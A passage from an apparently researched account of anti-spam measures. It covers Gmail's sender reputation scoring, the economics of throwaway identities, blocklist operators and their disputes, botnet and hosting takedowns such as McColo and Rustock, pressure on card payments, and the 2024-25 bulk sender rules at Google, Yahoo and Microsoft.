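```
score = good messages / (good messages + spam messages)
```

A domain that has sent 9,700 good messages and 300 spam messages has a score of 97 per cent. If a criminal hijacks one of its accounts to send spam, and Gmail recognises every new message as spam, the score drops below 80 per cent after about 2,100 of them. After 100,000 it is still almost 9 per cent, above the threshold for automatic rejection. A long good record therefore protects a sender for too long unless recent mail counts for more. Taylor and colleagues note that reputations could change very quickly in some circumstances.

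Google has published a coarser version of its scores for senders. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* describes four bands:

| Band | Sender's history | What happens to the mail |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | regularly sends a high volume of spam | Gmail almost always refuses it or marks it as spam |
| Low | regularly sends a significant volume of spam | Gmail is likely to mark it as spam |
| Medium | sends legitimate mail but occasionally spam | most of it fares reasonably well, unless spam levels rise notably |
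| High | has a very low spam rate and follows Gmail's guidelines | Gmail rarely marks it as spam |

The spam in these histories includes both messages that Gmail flagged automatically and messages that users reported. Gmail also temporarily slows down senders whose traffic rises suspiciously fast. Google says that being on a public blocklist is a possible reason for delivery errors, so even a provider with its own scores makes some use of other people's lists. Since 2024, it has also held bulk senders to a fixed complaint limit of 0.3 per cent.

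Spam Resource's *Google* (2025) reported that Google would stop showing senders their reputation bands at the end of September 2025. Google then postponed the change but still intends to make it. Google's *Learn about the deprecation of the old Postmaster Tools interface* explains that the bands are slow to reflect changes in a sender's behaviour, and can mislead because reputation is only one of many factors in delivery. The change concerns what senders can see, and Google hasn't announced that Gmail will stop keeping reputations.

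Complaints are an awkward measure because they depend on the filter's own decisions. Google calculates a sender's complaint rate from messages that reached the inbox. Once Gmail starts sending most of a spammer's mail to the spam folder, few people see or report it, so the spammer's rate can fall to zero, just as an excellent sender's can. Many users also never report anything. Taylor and colleagues point out that if fewer than half the recipients of a new kind of spam report it, a carelessly designed learning system could treat the unreported majority as good mail and learn to let more of it through.

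These records must be attached to a stable identity. If Gmail had scored the domain in the From line without checking it, any forger could have used a bank's good reputation and then ruined it. Gmail therefore ties a domain's published reputation to the exact domain that passed DKIM or SPF. In 2006, when few domains had adopted either standard, Google's engineers guessed which servers probably belonged to a domain. According to Metro, they could link 74 per cent of non-spam messages to a domain by one method or another, but only about 40 per cent of spam.

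New senders have no record. According to Word to the Wise, an email delivery consultancy, some receivers limit how much a new sender can deliver while they work out whether it is a spammer, or split its mail between the inbox and the spam folder. The consultancy says the sender's reputation improves if people look for the messages in the spam folder and mark them as "not spam".

### When a new identity pays

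Receivers need probation because a spammer with a bad reputation can throw the identity away and get another. Whether this is worthwhile comes down to a simple comparison:

```
p × n > c + w
```

Here p is the profit on each delivered message, n is the number of messages delivered before receivers blocklist the identity, c is the price of a new identity, and w is the cost of getting it through probation. As long as the left side is larger, the spammer can profitably keep replacing blocklisted identities.

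Suppose a spammer makes $10 on each order and gets one order for every 50,000 delivered messages, which is a fiftieth of a cent per message. The spammer delivers 200,000 messages a day from one domain, and a new domain costs $10. Probation, where receivers require it, means ten days of sending small amounts of acceptable mail at a cost of $3 a day. The result for each domain is then:

| Time before listing | Profit before listing | Result without probation | Result with probation |
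|---|---|---|---|
| 3 hours | $5 | loses $5 | loses $35 |
| 12 hours | $20 | gains $10 | loses $20 |
| 2 days | $80 | gains $70 | gains $40 |

The numbers are invented, but the example illustrates what receivers can do. Receivers can list a bad sender sooner, restrict how much a new one can send, or make probation more demanding. They have little say over the price of a domain, which registrars set. A waiting period alone does little to deter a spammer, who can register a hundred domains today and let them all age at once. Receivers do better to ask for a record of mail that people wanted, which takes more work to produce.

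Probation deters sellers of cheap goods better than it deters fraudsters. Criminals used a look-alike domain to take about €400,000 from an Indian bioscience company. They needed only one victim and a few messages, and with that much to gain, they could have paid for years of probation.

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models the same problem in general terms. A large group of players meet in random pairs, and each player chooses to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. If both cheat, neither gets anything. After every round, a fraction of the players, α, leave for good and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what a player has done under their current name, but players can take a new name at any time for free.

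If players had to keep their names, a mild rule would be enough to sustain cooperation. Everyone would cooperate with newcomers and with players who had behaved in the previous round, and would cheat only those who hadn't. Nearly everyone would then cooperate nearly all the time, for an average of almost 1 point per round. With free new names this rule fails, because a player can cheat, change names and be treated as a newcomer. The players could instead agree that any cheating would end all cooperation. In theory this works, but in practice one player who was malicious or pressed the wrong key would end cooperation for everyone.

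Friedman and Resnick's solution is to make newcomers "pay their dues". Established players sometimes cheat newcomers, who have to put up with it. Since anyone who changes names must pay the dues again, established players have a reason to keep their names clean. The average payoff per round is:

```
1 − α / (2 − α)
```

This comes to about 0.95 if a tenth of the players leave after each round, and about 0.89 if a fifth leave. Friedman and Resnick then prove that, if fewer than 30 per cent leave each round, no equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player can gain by abandoning) can do significantly better in a large population with occasional mistakes. So free names make some mistreatment of honest newcomers unavoidable, even with a better scoring formula.

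Distrust of newcomers probably causes a larger loss in email than this minimum. In the model, part of what a newcomer loses goes to an established player. When a receiver holds back mail from an honest new company, nobody receives what the company loses. Friedman and Resnick note that slow starts, in which newcomers begin with low stakes, are less efficient for this reason.

They consider two ways around the problem. One is to charge an entry fee for each name. This works if all players are alike, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats will keep out poor honest players. The other is to have a trusted intermediary issue each person a single name that can never be replaced. The intermediary could use a cryptographic blind signature to certify the name without learning whose it is. Players would distrust anyone without a certificate, so honest players would want one, and cooperation would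 return to nearly the level seen with fixed names. Email has no such intermediary, and anyone can buy as many domains as they can afford.

### Thin spreading and borrowed names

Spammers can also make each identity last longer by using it less. EmailKarma's *Announcing the Spamhaus CSS* quotes Spamhaus's description of "snowshoe" spam, which is spread across many addresses and domains as a snowshoe spreads a traveller's weight. A million messages from one address would stand out at once, but if 2,000 addresses share the work, each sends only 500, and a receiver who gets a small part of the total sees few messages from any one address.

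Word to the Wise's *Spamhaus rolls out anti-snowshoe filters* (2009) describes senders who used randomly generated domains such as dreamingdisposal.com and services that hide a registrant's name. They sent too little mail to attract close attention. Blocking whole ranges of addresses risked blocking legitimate senders. In CircleID's *Snowshoe Spam* (2014), a writer who worked on filtering recalls spammers who took 50 addresses in a block of 256, with legitimate senders on the others. Checking the content didn't help much, because the messages resembled ordinary marketing.

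Spamhaus responded in 2009 with the CSS list, which then stood for Composite Snow-Shoe. It lists low-volume addresses that show signs of belonging to one operation. Spamhaus reported that the new list more than doubled the SBL's effectiveness at blocking spam in its own tests. It also reported that many hosting companies noticed the listings and removed the spammers. These removals matter just as much in the long run, because a spammer who has to find a new host pays more for each new set of addresses.

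IPv6, the newer address system, makes it even easier to spread spam thinly across many addresses, because a single customer can have billions of billions of them. A list of individual IPv6 addresses would be useless. According to Spamhaus' *Combined Spam Sources (CSS)*, the CSS blocklist therefore lists single addresses in IPv4 but blocks of 2^64 addresses in IPv6.

Any list based on observed spam also leaves a delay between an address's first spam and its listing, and much spam used to get through in that time. Some operators responded by listing the domains that spam linked to, and filters began checking the links in messages against these lists. Filters could then easily recognise a spammer who moved to a new address but still advertised the same website.

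Other spammers use someone else's reputation instead of building their own. Taylor and colleagues describe spammers who used programs to open thousands of accounts at respected free mail services. Mail from these accounts passed SPF and DKIM and came from a domain that receivers couldn't block without losing legitimate mail. The services required each new customer to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be hard for computers, but spammers passed the puzzles on to people. Some were paid to solve them, and others solved them to get into a website, without knowing they were helping spammers.

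Spammers have also exploited the reputations of legitimate websites. They break into a site, add a file that redirects visitors to their own site, and send out links to the legitimate address. In 2014 Spamhaus introduced separate reply codes for the domains of hacked sites, so that receivers could treat them differently from domains that spammers had registered.

When spammers send mail under an email service's name, that service is best placed to stop them because it can close their accounts. But it has less information than a receiver does, since it seldom learns what recipients thought of a message. Taylor and colleagues found outgoing spam harder to prevent than incoming spam for this reason.

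### Innocent users

Blocklists do the most harm when several people share an address. A large provider sends all its customers' mail through a few servers, so spam from a handful of infected home computers can get those servers listed and block everyone else's mail. In May 2016 a blocklist called SORBS, the Spam and Open Relay Blocking System, was blocking mail servers of Telstra, Australia's largest internet provider. Homes and offices whose computers share one public address run the same risk on a smaller scale. Where providers reassign addresses, a new customer can also inherit the previous customer's listing. Short expiry periods like that of CSS limit this harm, but they also let a spammer who waits use the address again.

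SORBS also listed some neighbours on purpose. If a provider ignored complaints, SORBS could list its entire network, including customers who had done nothing wrong, as an "escalated listing". It reasoned that some providers don't care about spam until their paying customers complain. This puts pressure on the provider, which is the right party, but it also harms customers who can't get themselves removed because their own conduct didn't cause the listing.

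Operators also disagree about what belongs on a list. In April 2021 SORBS listed about 512 million addresses. It listed some 381 million (74 per cent) because it believed that providers assigned them dynamically to end users, and about 49 million because of spam. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist now has more than 1.4 billion addresses. The two lists had different criteria and the figures are from different years, so neither operator was necessarily wrong. But a person running a mail server at home might have got through to one receiver and not to another.

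Spamhaus says its lists cause very few false positives, meaning legitimate messages that receivers refuse because of a listing. A receiver can't easily check this, because it never sees the content of mail that it refuses during the connection. Senders know more about the mistakes because they get an error message, but they have no say in which lists the receiver uses. Receivers can reduce the damage by counting a listing as one factor in a spam score, but they then have to accept and process more spam.

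### Who controls the list operators?

Levine writes that an administrator who uses a blocklist is "entrusting part of his or her server management" to the people who run it. These operators are usually private parties whom nobody elects or licenses. John Gilmore, an internet activist who deliberately ran an open relay, accused them of breaking antitrust law. He argued that one person may refuse mail, but ten million who combine to refuse it are exercising monopoly power. Campaign groups including the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to "stealth blocking", in which internet providers used the lists without telling their customers.

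Blocklist operators reply that they only publish information and that each receiver decides how to use it. An administrator can indeed drop a bad list by changing one line in a settings file, but a company sending email can't do this for its customers' receivers, even if they all trust the same list.

MAPS was so sure of its right to publish that it put up a page headed "How to Sue Us". At least three companies sued it in 2000. In the best-known case, which came later, the American bulk mailer e360 Insight sued Spamhaus in the United States for listing it as a spammer. Spamhaus, then based in Britain, did not accept the court's jurisdiction and did not defend itself. In 2006 the court ordered it by default to pay $11.7 million, without a trial of whether the listing was justified. An appeals court cut the award to $3 in 2011. The case showed how hard it was to hold a foreign list operator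 to account in court, but it did not settle what an operator owes to a sender it lists by mistake.

Some opponents attacked the blocklists instead. In 2003 unknown attackers flooded several of them with traffic. Osirusoft, which ran a number of blocklists, shut them down that August after weeks of almost continuous attack.

Michelle Sullivan founded the SORBS blocklist in Queensland in 2001. It passed to the software company GFI in 2009 and to the security firm Proofpoint in 2011, which closed it on 5 June 2024. The owner of a private list can close it at any time, and receivers have to notice and stop consulting it. Levine had warned in 2010 that some operators closed a list by emptying it, but others listed every address on the internet, which made anyone still using the list refuse all mail.

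## Cutting spammers off from networks, hosts and banks

A blocklisted spammer can keep sending from another address. Some operators, companies and courts therefore targeted services that spammers might find harder to replace. Infected computers need an internet connection, the servers that control them need a host, and the shops advertised in spam need a bank to process payments.

### Access providers and port 25

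The owner of an infected computer usually doesn't know it is infected, but the company that sells the owner internet access can notice the traffic and cut it off. In the 2000s this looked hard to organise, because the world had somewhere between 4,000 and 100,000 such companies. Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues investigated how many of them mattered in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation* (2010). They used a spam trap covering a whole domain, which received 63 billion spam messages from 2005 to 2008. About 138 million IP addresses connected to it, and most probably belonged to infected computers, since botnets sent an estimated 80 to 90 per cent of spam at the time. The researchers then identified the addresses that belonged to 200 large access providers in 40 countries.

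Ten providers held about 30 per cent of the addresses worldwide, and 50 held over half. The other 150 added only 8 percentage points. Counting addresses only roughly measures the number of computers, because several computers can share one address and one computer can use many in turn, but daily counts showed the same pattern. Much of the problem was therefore in the networks of a few dozen well-known companies that any regulator could find.

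Those companies also had room to do better. Providers with similar numbers of customers often differed a hundredfold in how many infected machines they had, and even within Germany or the United States the difference was at least tenfold. The same laws and market evidently allowed very different results. One provider with over four million customers told the researchers that it contacted about 1,000 of them a month about infections. If 5 per cent of its customers' machines were infected, a typical estimate, there were about 200,000 infected machines, and even at 1 per cent there were about 40,000.

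The likely reason is that a provider pays for every call to a customer, while most of the benefit goes to strangers who receive less spam. Customers can't tell which providers are careful, so being careful doesn't win business either. Blocklists put some pressure on providers to be careful, because customers call the help desk when their mail bounces. Van Eeten and colleagues found that large providers did slightly better per customer than small ones, although other researchers had feared that the biggest providers were too big to block and could ignore this pressure.

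Blocking port 25 takes less work than contacting customers one by one. A port is a number that identifies which service a connection is for, and mail servers accept mail from each other on port 25. Since home users' mail normally goes through their provider's server, the provider can stop customers' computers from connecting to port 25 anywhere outside its network. A bot (an infected computer in a botnet) then can't reach foo.com's server. Spamhaus's Policy Blocklist has the same purpose but protects only the receivers who use it, while a block at the sending end protects all receivers.

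In various cases, van Eeten and colleagues saw spam from a provider fall after the provider blocked the port, then return to its old volume within about a month. Bots that could no longer connect directly began to send through the provider's own mail servers, as an ordinary customer would, and each sent too little to exceed the limit on messages per customer. The researchers mention this while discussing the weaknesses of their data and don't give the number of providers, so it doesn't show that port blocking usually fails. Even where the volume came back, the spam now passed through machines that the provider ran and had to keep off blocklists, so the provider had more reason to look for the infected customers.

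### The disconnection of McColo

Bots get their instructions from control servers, which also need a host. In 2008 many of these servers were at McColo, a small hosting company in San Jose, California. According to Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, the company's customers included the controllers of six major botnets, fake pharmacies, and people who hosted images of child sexual abuse. Martin (2009), in *Spam levels recover*, attributes more than 75 per cent of the world's spam to the botnets.

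Spamhaus' *Another one bytes the dust* recalls that Spamhaus and others had been warning about McColo for several years, but complaints to the company had achieved nothing. Linux Today's *Unplugging the World's Biggest Spam Host Temporarily* attributes this partly to large network companies having thousands of customers, which makes it nearly impossible to police them all. In November 2008 Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, gathered evidence from security researchers and took it to Hurricane Electric and Global Crossing, the two companies that connected McColo to the internet. Both cut it off on 11 November. Dark Reading's *Hosting King Of Spam And Botnets Shut Down, For Now* reports that Hurricane Electric's marketing director told Krebs the company had looked into the matter, said "Holy cow!" and ended every connection within the hour.

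The two companies didn't need a court order, because McColo had broken their terms of use. They could have acted years earlier, but did so only once they had the evidence in one place and knew that a newspaper was about to publish it. Spamhaus concluded that only a large joint effort that included the press could dislodge such a host.

Spam fell immediately, but reports of the drop ranged from 5 to 90 per cent. The security firm IronPort measured a fall of about 66 per cent, according to *Host of Internet Spam Groups is Cut Off* (Krebs, 2008). Google's review of the year's spam, *2008* (2009), gives 70 per cent, and Spamhaus saw a fall of about 60 per cent. *Understanding the World's Worst Spamming Botnet* (Mori, Esquivel and colleagues, 2009) found a reduction of 40 to 50 per cent at a company in Tokyo and at a site on a research network.

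Spamhaus thinks the lowest figures came from receivers that counted only the spam that got past their blocklists. Blocklists already stopped most botnet spam, so there was little of it in those counts to disappear. Clayton's data, which cover a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers over seven weeks in October and November 2008, are consistent with this. For the few customers whose mail the provider checked against a list of bad addresses, the amount that the list caught fell by a larger proportion than spam as a whole. Another check that used little computing power, which refused mail to addresses that didn't exist, had stopped as many as 900,000 messages on some days but now stopped about 50,000. The remaining spam came from senders whom these two checks were less likely to catch, so the provider depended more on filters that examined the content of messages.

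The provider's early defences still worked after the disconnection. Before it, all the checks ahead of the content filter together removed between 32 and 56 per cent of spam, depending on the day, and afterwards they removed a steady 43 per cent or so. But the disconnection had stopped a lot of spam that receivers with good blocklists would have rejected anyway, so those receivers gained less from it than the headlines suggested.

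### How the botnets came back

On Saturday 15 November McColo bought, through a reseller, a new connection to a San Jose router belonging to the Swedish company TeliaSonera. TeliaSonera quickly cut it off after complaints (Kirk, 2008). Spamhaus says the connection lasted no more than a few hours. eWeek's *McColo Shutdown Strands Tons of Zombies* reports the security firm FireEye's estimate that in that time thousands of computers in the Rustock botnet had probably connected to a new control server in Russia.

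The operators of Srizbi, the largest of the botnets, had prepared for such a loss. Each of its roughly 500,000 infected machines contained a program that generated random-looking domain names. If a machine lost its control server, it tried these names in turn. The operators could generate the same names, so they only had to register one and put a new server behind it. The Register (2008) reported that the botnet had briefly reconnected in this way to servers in Estonia before those were shut down too. A third botnet, Mega-D, had new control servers within three weeks, according to iTnews' *Botnets crawl back after McColo shutdown*, and by then spam volume had doubled from its low point.

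By the second half of March 2009, Google (2009) was seeing as much spam as before the disconnection. Mori and colleagues found that spam at the research site had nearly returned to its old level in April, but at the Tokyo company it was still only about half its peak. They identified Srizbi's messages by the unusual combination of technical settings its software used to open connections. Srizbi had sent 30 to 45 per cent of the company's spam between April and July 2008, but only 2 to 8 per cent in the first three months of 2009. Other Windows computers sent between 9 and 14 million messages a month in both periods, so most of Srizbi's spam had not yet been replaced there. Srizbi's old version never returned. A newer version, active since late October 2008, also stopped at the disconnection and resumed about two weeks later, but it never spread as widely.

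The disconnection also had drawbacks. Spamhaus expected the gangs to infect many more computers to replace those they had lost, and assumed that police investigations of McColo's customers would suffer. On a network operators' mailing list, one participant contrasted the quick disconnection with a police search that would collect hundreds of terabytes of data and perhaps produce results five years later. Waters (2008), in *McColo*, replied that disconnecting the host didn't rule out a police search.

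Later disconnections achieved less. Google's *Q1'10 spam & virus trends from Postini* (2010) reports that spam recovered in less than a month after the host 3FN went offline in 2009, and in two days after Real Host did. Spammers had learned not to depend on one host. Google also saw signs that spammers were building sturdier botnets that sent less spam, or running botnets below capacity to avoid attention.

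### Rustock and the decline of 2010 to 2011

Security companies and governments then targeted the botnets themselves. They crippled Mega-D, a botnet of at least 250,000 computers, in late 2009, and several others in early 2010. Spam in the first quarter of 2010 was 12 per cent lower than in the previous quarter but 6 per cent higher than a year earlier. Google concluded that spammers who lost one botnet bought, rented or built another.

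The most ambitious takedown was of the Rustock botnet, which had at one point sent 47.5 per cent of all spam. Microsoft's *Taking Down Botnets* (2011) estimates that Rustock controlled about a million computers. It also says that the frauds Rustock advertised included fake Microsoft lotteries, which gave the company a direct interest in stopping it. The blog Krebs on Security (2011) reports that Microsoft persuaded a federal judge to let it seize the control servers' hard drives and reroute their internet addresses. On 16 March 2011, two US marshals, two forensic experts and a Microsoft lawyer arrived unannounced at a hosting company in Kansas City. According to IT Pro's *Microsoft takes credit for Rustock shutdown*, the operation took servers from five hosting providers in seven American cities.

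Unlike the McColo shutdown, the Rustock takedown was a surprise. Threatpost's *Rustock* notes that the court procedure gave the botnet's operator no warning and so no chance to move elsewhere. But seizing servers doesn't disinfect the computers they control, and Krebs on Security (2011) pointed out that Srizbi's operators had regained control of infected machines after an earlier takedown. The number of addresses infected with Rustock, however, fell from 1,601,619 in March to 702,860 in June, a 56 per cent reduction, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft chops Rustock botnet in half*.

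Spam had already dropped sharply before the marshals arrived. Symantec's *Spam now accounts for 78.6 percent of all email traffic* (2011) reports that daily spam volume fell from 80.2 billion messages to 33.5 billion around the end of December 2010, when Rustock and two smaller botnets stopped sending. In January 2011 the volume was 65.9 per cent lower than a year earlier. Symantec found no evidence that anyone had disrupted Rustock. During the pause, Rustock's operators used the infected computers to generate fake clicks on advertisements. Spamming resumed on 10 January at a much lower level.

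Symantec attributes part of the decline to the closure in October 2010 of Spamit, a programme that paid spammers to advertise online pharmacies. It also suspects that other pharmacy spam operations were merging and reorganising. The takedown in March therefore can't explain the whole decline. Rustock's operators still had their computers and control servers in December, but the market for their services had changed.

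### Following the money

Spammers of this period were mostly advertisers for affiliate programmes, which ran the online shops, took the payments, arranged delivery, and paid the spammer 30 to 50 per cent of each sale. Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues traced this business from the spam email to the delivered goods in *Click Trajectories* (2011). One of their examples began on 27 October 2010 with an email from the Grum botnet. The email linked to a domain from a Russian registrar, with a DNS server in China and a web server in Brazil. The payment page was on a machine in Turkey, and the money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. Ten days later, an order of pills arrived from Chennai, India.

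To find the stage at which sellers had the fewest alternatives, the researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from three months of spam and made over 100 purchases of medicines, fake luxury goods and pirated software. They could identify the merchant's bank, which receives card payments on the seller's behalf, for 76 purchases, and these involved only 13 banks. Three of the banks served the shops behind more than 95 per cent of the spam for these goods. That percentage measures the volume of spam, not the value of sales, and assumes that all the shops in a programme used the same bank, as nearly all the test purchases suggested.

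Some other services were also concentrated. One Russian registrar, NauNet, had registered almost 40 per cent of the advertised domains. But a seller could buy new domains for under $1 each, and rent a web server from a host that ignored complaints for as little as about $30 a month. A new merchant account took days or weeks to arrange and required a bank willing to accept risky business. Four months later, many programmes still used the same banks, most of those that had moved had gone to another of the 13, and the researchers found only one new bank.

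Levchenko and colleagues proposed that American banks refuse card payments to the few banks on a "financial blacklist". Visa and MasterCard instead relied on their existing contracts with member banks. According to Krebs on Security (2012), these contracts forbid merchants to sell goods that are illegal in the buyer's country. In 2011 Visa tightened its rules for online pharmacies and raised its fines. If a shop was counterfeiting a company's products, the company could now make a test purchase and complain to the card network, which traced the merchant's bank and told it to act or face a penalty.

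McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012), in *Priceless*, measured the results. Over two years they attempted 676 purchases from 25 pharmacy programmes and 15 sellers of pirated software, and 429 succeeded, through 30 banks. They also obtained records of about 170 complaints. When a complaint led to an account's closure, it almost always disappeared within 30 days. The researchers then looked at the next purchase from the same programme:

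| Next purchase after an account went out of use | No complaint | Pharmacy, after complaint | Software, after complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| went through the same bank | 67 (36%) | 3 (9%) | 2 (13%) |
| went through a different bank | 84 (45%) | 25 (78%) | 8 (50%) |
| never succeeded again | 34 (18%) | 4 (13%) | 6 (38%) |

Complaints clearly drove sellers away from their banks, but they didn't make pharmacies more likely to stop taking cards, and the numbers for software are small. Some later purchases may also have failed because sellers had learned to recognise the researchers. Each move was still expensive, because banks commonly hold back 10 per cent of a risky merchant's revenue for three to six months to cover refunds. A programme that lost its account could forfeit more than $1 million.

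The software sellers suffered most because one large manufacturer complained about all of them from November 2011 and pursued every new account they opened. One programme told its spammers that its bank had stopped working and that it was closing while it looked for another. A member of a Russian forum wrote that "the sun is setting on the OEM era", OEM being the trade's name for pirated software, and a week later a participant reported that all such programmes had closed. But two had survived by dropping that manufacturer's products, so it had no right to complain about them.

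Pharmacies, which had more money and faced less systematic pressure, found more ways around it. Some replaced Viagra with its unbranded equivalent to avoid trademark complaints. Others disguised their sales as cosmetics or groceries. In 2010 nearly 90 per cent of pharmacy payments carried the right category code, but by the last two months of the study about 70 per cent carried a wrong one. Some pharmacies demanded a copy of the customer's photo ID to keep out investigators, and one spammer complained that only about 10 per cent of his orders were now going through. Software sellers tried to switch to PayPal or Bitcoin, but by all accounts they failed.

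*Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* (McCoy, 2016) describes intermediaries who specialised in getting card payments for counterfeiters despite complaints. More recently, the security company Recorded Future found fraudulent shops hiding the connection between their websites and their merchant accounts, which makes it harder to use a test purchase against the rest of the network (*Market Opportunities and Advanced Strategies Increase the Impact and Resilience*).

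### Why banks were harder to replace

| Point of attack | Concentration | How spammers replaced it | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access providers | 50 held over half of spam-sending addresses | the provider's own mail servers, often within a month | the provider |
| Hosting | one company served six major botnets | other hosts, in four months after McColo and two days after Real Host | the host, its upstream networks, courts |
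| Payment | three banks served over 95% of spam for three kinds of goods | another bank, after days or weeks and at high cost | the merchant's bank and the card networks |

Concentration alone was a poor guide to how much an intervention would hurt spammers. They had gathered at McColo for convenience and could spread out to other hosts once it became dangerous, whereas their shops used the same few banks because hardly any others would accept them. Infected computers were spread thinly across providers' networks, but this mattered less than the fact that every provider had to run a mail server, which gave the bots another way to send spam.

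The companies with the power to act often had little reason to use it. Access providers bore the cost of protecting other companies' customers, and McColo's upstream networks acted only when a reporter called. BuzzFeed News' *Two-Card Monte* found that Visa and Mastercard could exclude fraudulent merchants and the banks that serve them, but rarely did. A Visa executive testified that excluding merchants wasn't worthwhile because they could get around it. The most successful campaign against spam-advertised shops had a determined sponsor, a software manufacturer defending its own sales.

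That motive also limited the campaign's reach. Pressure on card payments could make it unprofitable to advertise counterfeit goods, but it didn't affect criminals who sold nothing and so needed no merchant account. These include people who send phishing mail to steal passwords and fraudsters who persuade companies to make bank transfers.

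## Entry rules set by the large mailbox providers

Card networks could hurt spammers because few banks would take the spammers' business. A few companies also run a large share of inboxes, and they can refuse mail. For years they only recommended SPF, DKIM and DMARC. In 2024 Google and Yahoo made all three a condition of delivery for large senders, and Microsoft did the same in 2025.

Google began requiring some form of authentication for mail to Gmail addresses in 2022. *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* (Kumaran, 2023) reports that the number of unauthenticated messages Gmail users received then fell by 75 per cent. But many bulk senders still hadn't set up their systems properly, which let attackers "easily hide in their midst". Kumaran, who manages Gmail's security products, announced the stricter rules in October 2023, with a statement of support from Yahoo.

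### What the rules require

Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* defines a bulk sender as anyone who sends close to 5,000 messages or more to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours. Google adds up the mail from a domain and its subdomains, so a company that sends 2,500 messages from solarmora.com and 2,500 from promotions.solarmora.com qualifies. A sender that reaches this volume once is permanently classified as a bulk sender. The rules don't cover mail to the Google Workspace accounts that organisations use.

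Microsoft also sets its threshold at 5,000 messages, but Yahoo won't specify a number. Yahoo counts forged messages towards its threshold, according to its *FAQs*, so a forger could in principle cause a small domain to be classed as a bulk sender.

| | Google | Yahoo | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | February 2024 | February 2024 | May 2025 |
| SPF and DKIM | both | both | both, and both must pass |
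| DMARC | a record, with a policy of at least "none" | same | same |
| From line | aligned with SPF or DKIM | same | same |
| Unsubscribing from marketing mail | one click | one click | a working link, recommended only |
| Complaints | below 0.3% | below 0.3% | no fixed limit announced |

Yahoo's complaint limit comes from Palisade's *Yahoo bulk sender requirements*, a summary by an email authentication company.

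Google's *Email sender guidelines* require even people who send only a few messages to use SPF or DKIM, an encrypted connection, and matching forward and reverse DNS records. A reverse lookup finds the name for an IP address, and a forward lookup finds the address for a name. If the bank's server is at 192.0.2.17 and the reverse record gives mail.bank.example, the address record for mail.bank.example must give 192.0.2.17. Whoever controls the IP address normally sets the reverse record, and the domain's owner sets the address record, so a match shows that they agree on the server's name and address.

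For one-click unsubscribing, the sender adds two headings to each marketing message:

```
List-Unsubscribe-Post: List-Unsubscribe=One-Click
List-Unsubscribe: <https://solarmora.com/unsubscribe/example>
```

Gmail can then show an unsubscribe button beside the sender's name. Clicking it sends a request to that web address, and the sender must take the reader off the list within two days, without first sending them to a page of options. Receipts and password resets are exempt. Gmail shows the button only for messages that pass its own checks, which matters because in the 1990s a removal request often brought more spam.

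The complaint limit of 0.3 per cent means 15 complaints for every 5,000 messages that reach the inbox. Google advises senders to stay below 0.1 per cent, or five complaints. A bulk sender who goes over 0.3 per cent can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below the limit for seven days in a row. Complaints also damage the sender's reputation, so delivery suffers well before the rate reaches 0.3 per cent.

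### From warnings to refusals

Google introduced the penalties in stages. From February 2024 it returned temporary errors for a small share of the messages that broke the rules. A mail server normally tries again after a temporary error, so the message was usually just delayed, and the sender could learn from the error code what to fix. Code 4.7.27, for example, means that SPF didn't pass. In April 2024 Google began to reject some of the offending mail outright, but it put off enforcing the DMARC and unsubscribe rules until June at the earliest.

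In November 2025 Google began refusing more email, both temporarily and permanently. Spam Resource's *Google warns* (2025) points out that the requirements did not change. Google still refuses email or sends it to the spam folder mainly for technical faults, such as failed authentication or missing reverse DNS. Senders with too many complaints or no unsubscribe button lose access to support. So do senders without a DMARC record, although Google also lists a temporary error for that fault.

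Microsoft moved faster. It announced its rules on 2 April 2025 in *Strengthening Email Ecosystem* (Puneeth, 2025). The first version, which survives in a copy titled *Outlook.com New Requirements for High‐Volume Senders*, said that offending mail would go to the junk folder from 5 May and be refused from some later date. On 29 April Microsoft decided to refuse it straight away, to "remove any confusion on why a message was in the junk folder", as quoted in Windows Report's *Microsoft brings strict rules for bulk sending of Outlook emails*. A refused sender gets an error message, whereas mail can sit in a junk folder without either side knowing. Microsoft's *Fix NDR error "550 5.7.515" in Outlook.com* describes refusal, but its *Policies, Practices, and Guidelines* is out of date and still has the junk folder first.

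### What changed at Gmail and beyond

Google gave its results to the journalist Davey Winder in October 2024, and mundo1phone reposted his article as *Google Confirms New Gmail Security Boost For 2.5 Billion Users* (2024). Google said that Gmail users were receiving 65 per cent fewer unauthenticated messages, that there were 265 billion fewer such messages in 2024, and that 50 per cent more bulk senders had started to follow good security practice. If the first two figures describe the same traffic, roughly 140 billion unauthenticated messages were still arriving.

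These figures count unauthenticated mail, not spam. If a shop that sends a million newsletters a day starts to sign them, the daily count falls by a million, but its customers get the same mail as before. A spammer's mail can also drop out of the count if the spammer publishes an SPF record, even if the spammer sends just as much. Some of the missing messages were presumably forgeries, but Winder's article gives no number for them.

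Google has a figure closer to actual harm. Wen (2024), in *Email scams surge over the holiday*, reports that in the first month of the 2024 holiday season users reported 35 per cent fewer scams in their inboxes than a year earlier. Wen credits new filters, including a language model trained on spam and phishing that by itself blocks 20 per cent more spam than before. The sender rules may also have helped, but the figure doesn't separate their effect from that of the filters.

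Marketers did not clearly become more welcome. Validity's *Email Deliverability 2025 Benchmark Report* (2025) covers commercial mail that recipients had signed up for. Complaint rates fell in June 2024, then rose sharply for the rest of the year, along with mail volume. Between the first and last quarters, the share of this mail that providers blocked or delayed fell from 11.9 to 9.1 per cent, but the share they accepted and then sent to spam folders on other grounds rose from 4.5 to 8.6 per cent.

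The rules led many domains to add DNS records. Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter* reports that 2.5 million domains added authentication or DMARC records in the first 60 days of 2024. dmarcian's *The Rise of DMARC Adoption* found that most of the newcomers stopped at the required minimum, a policy of "none". Both companies sell DMARC services.

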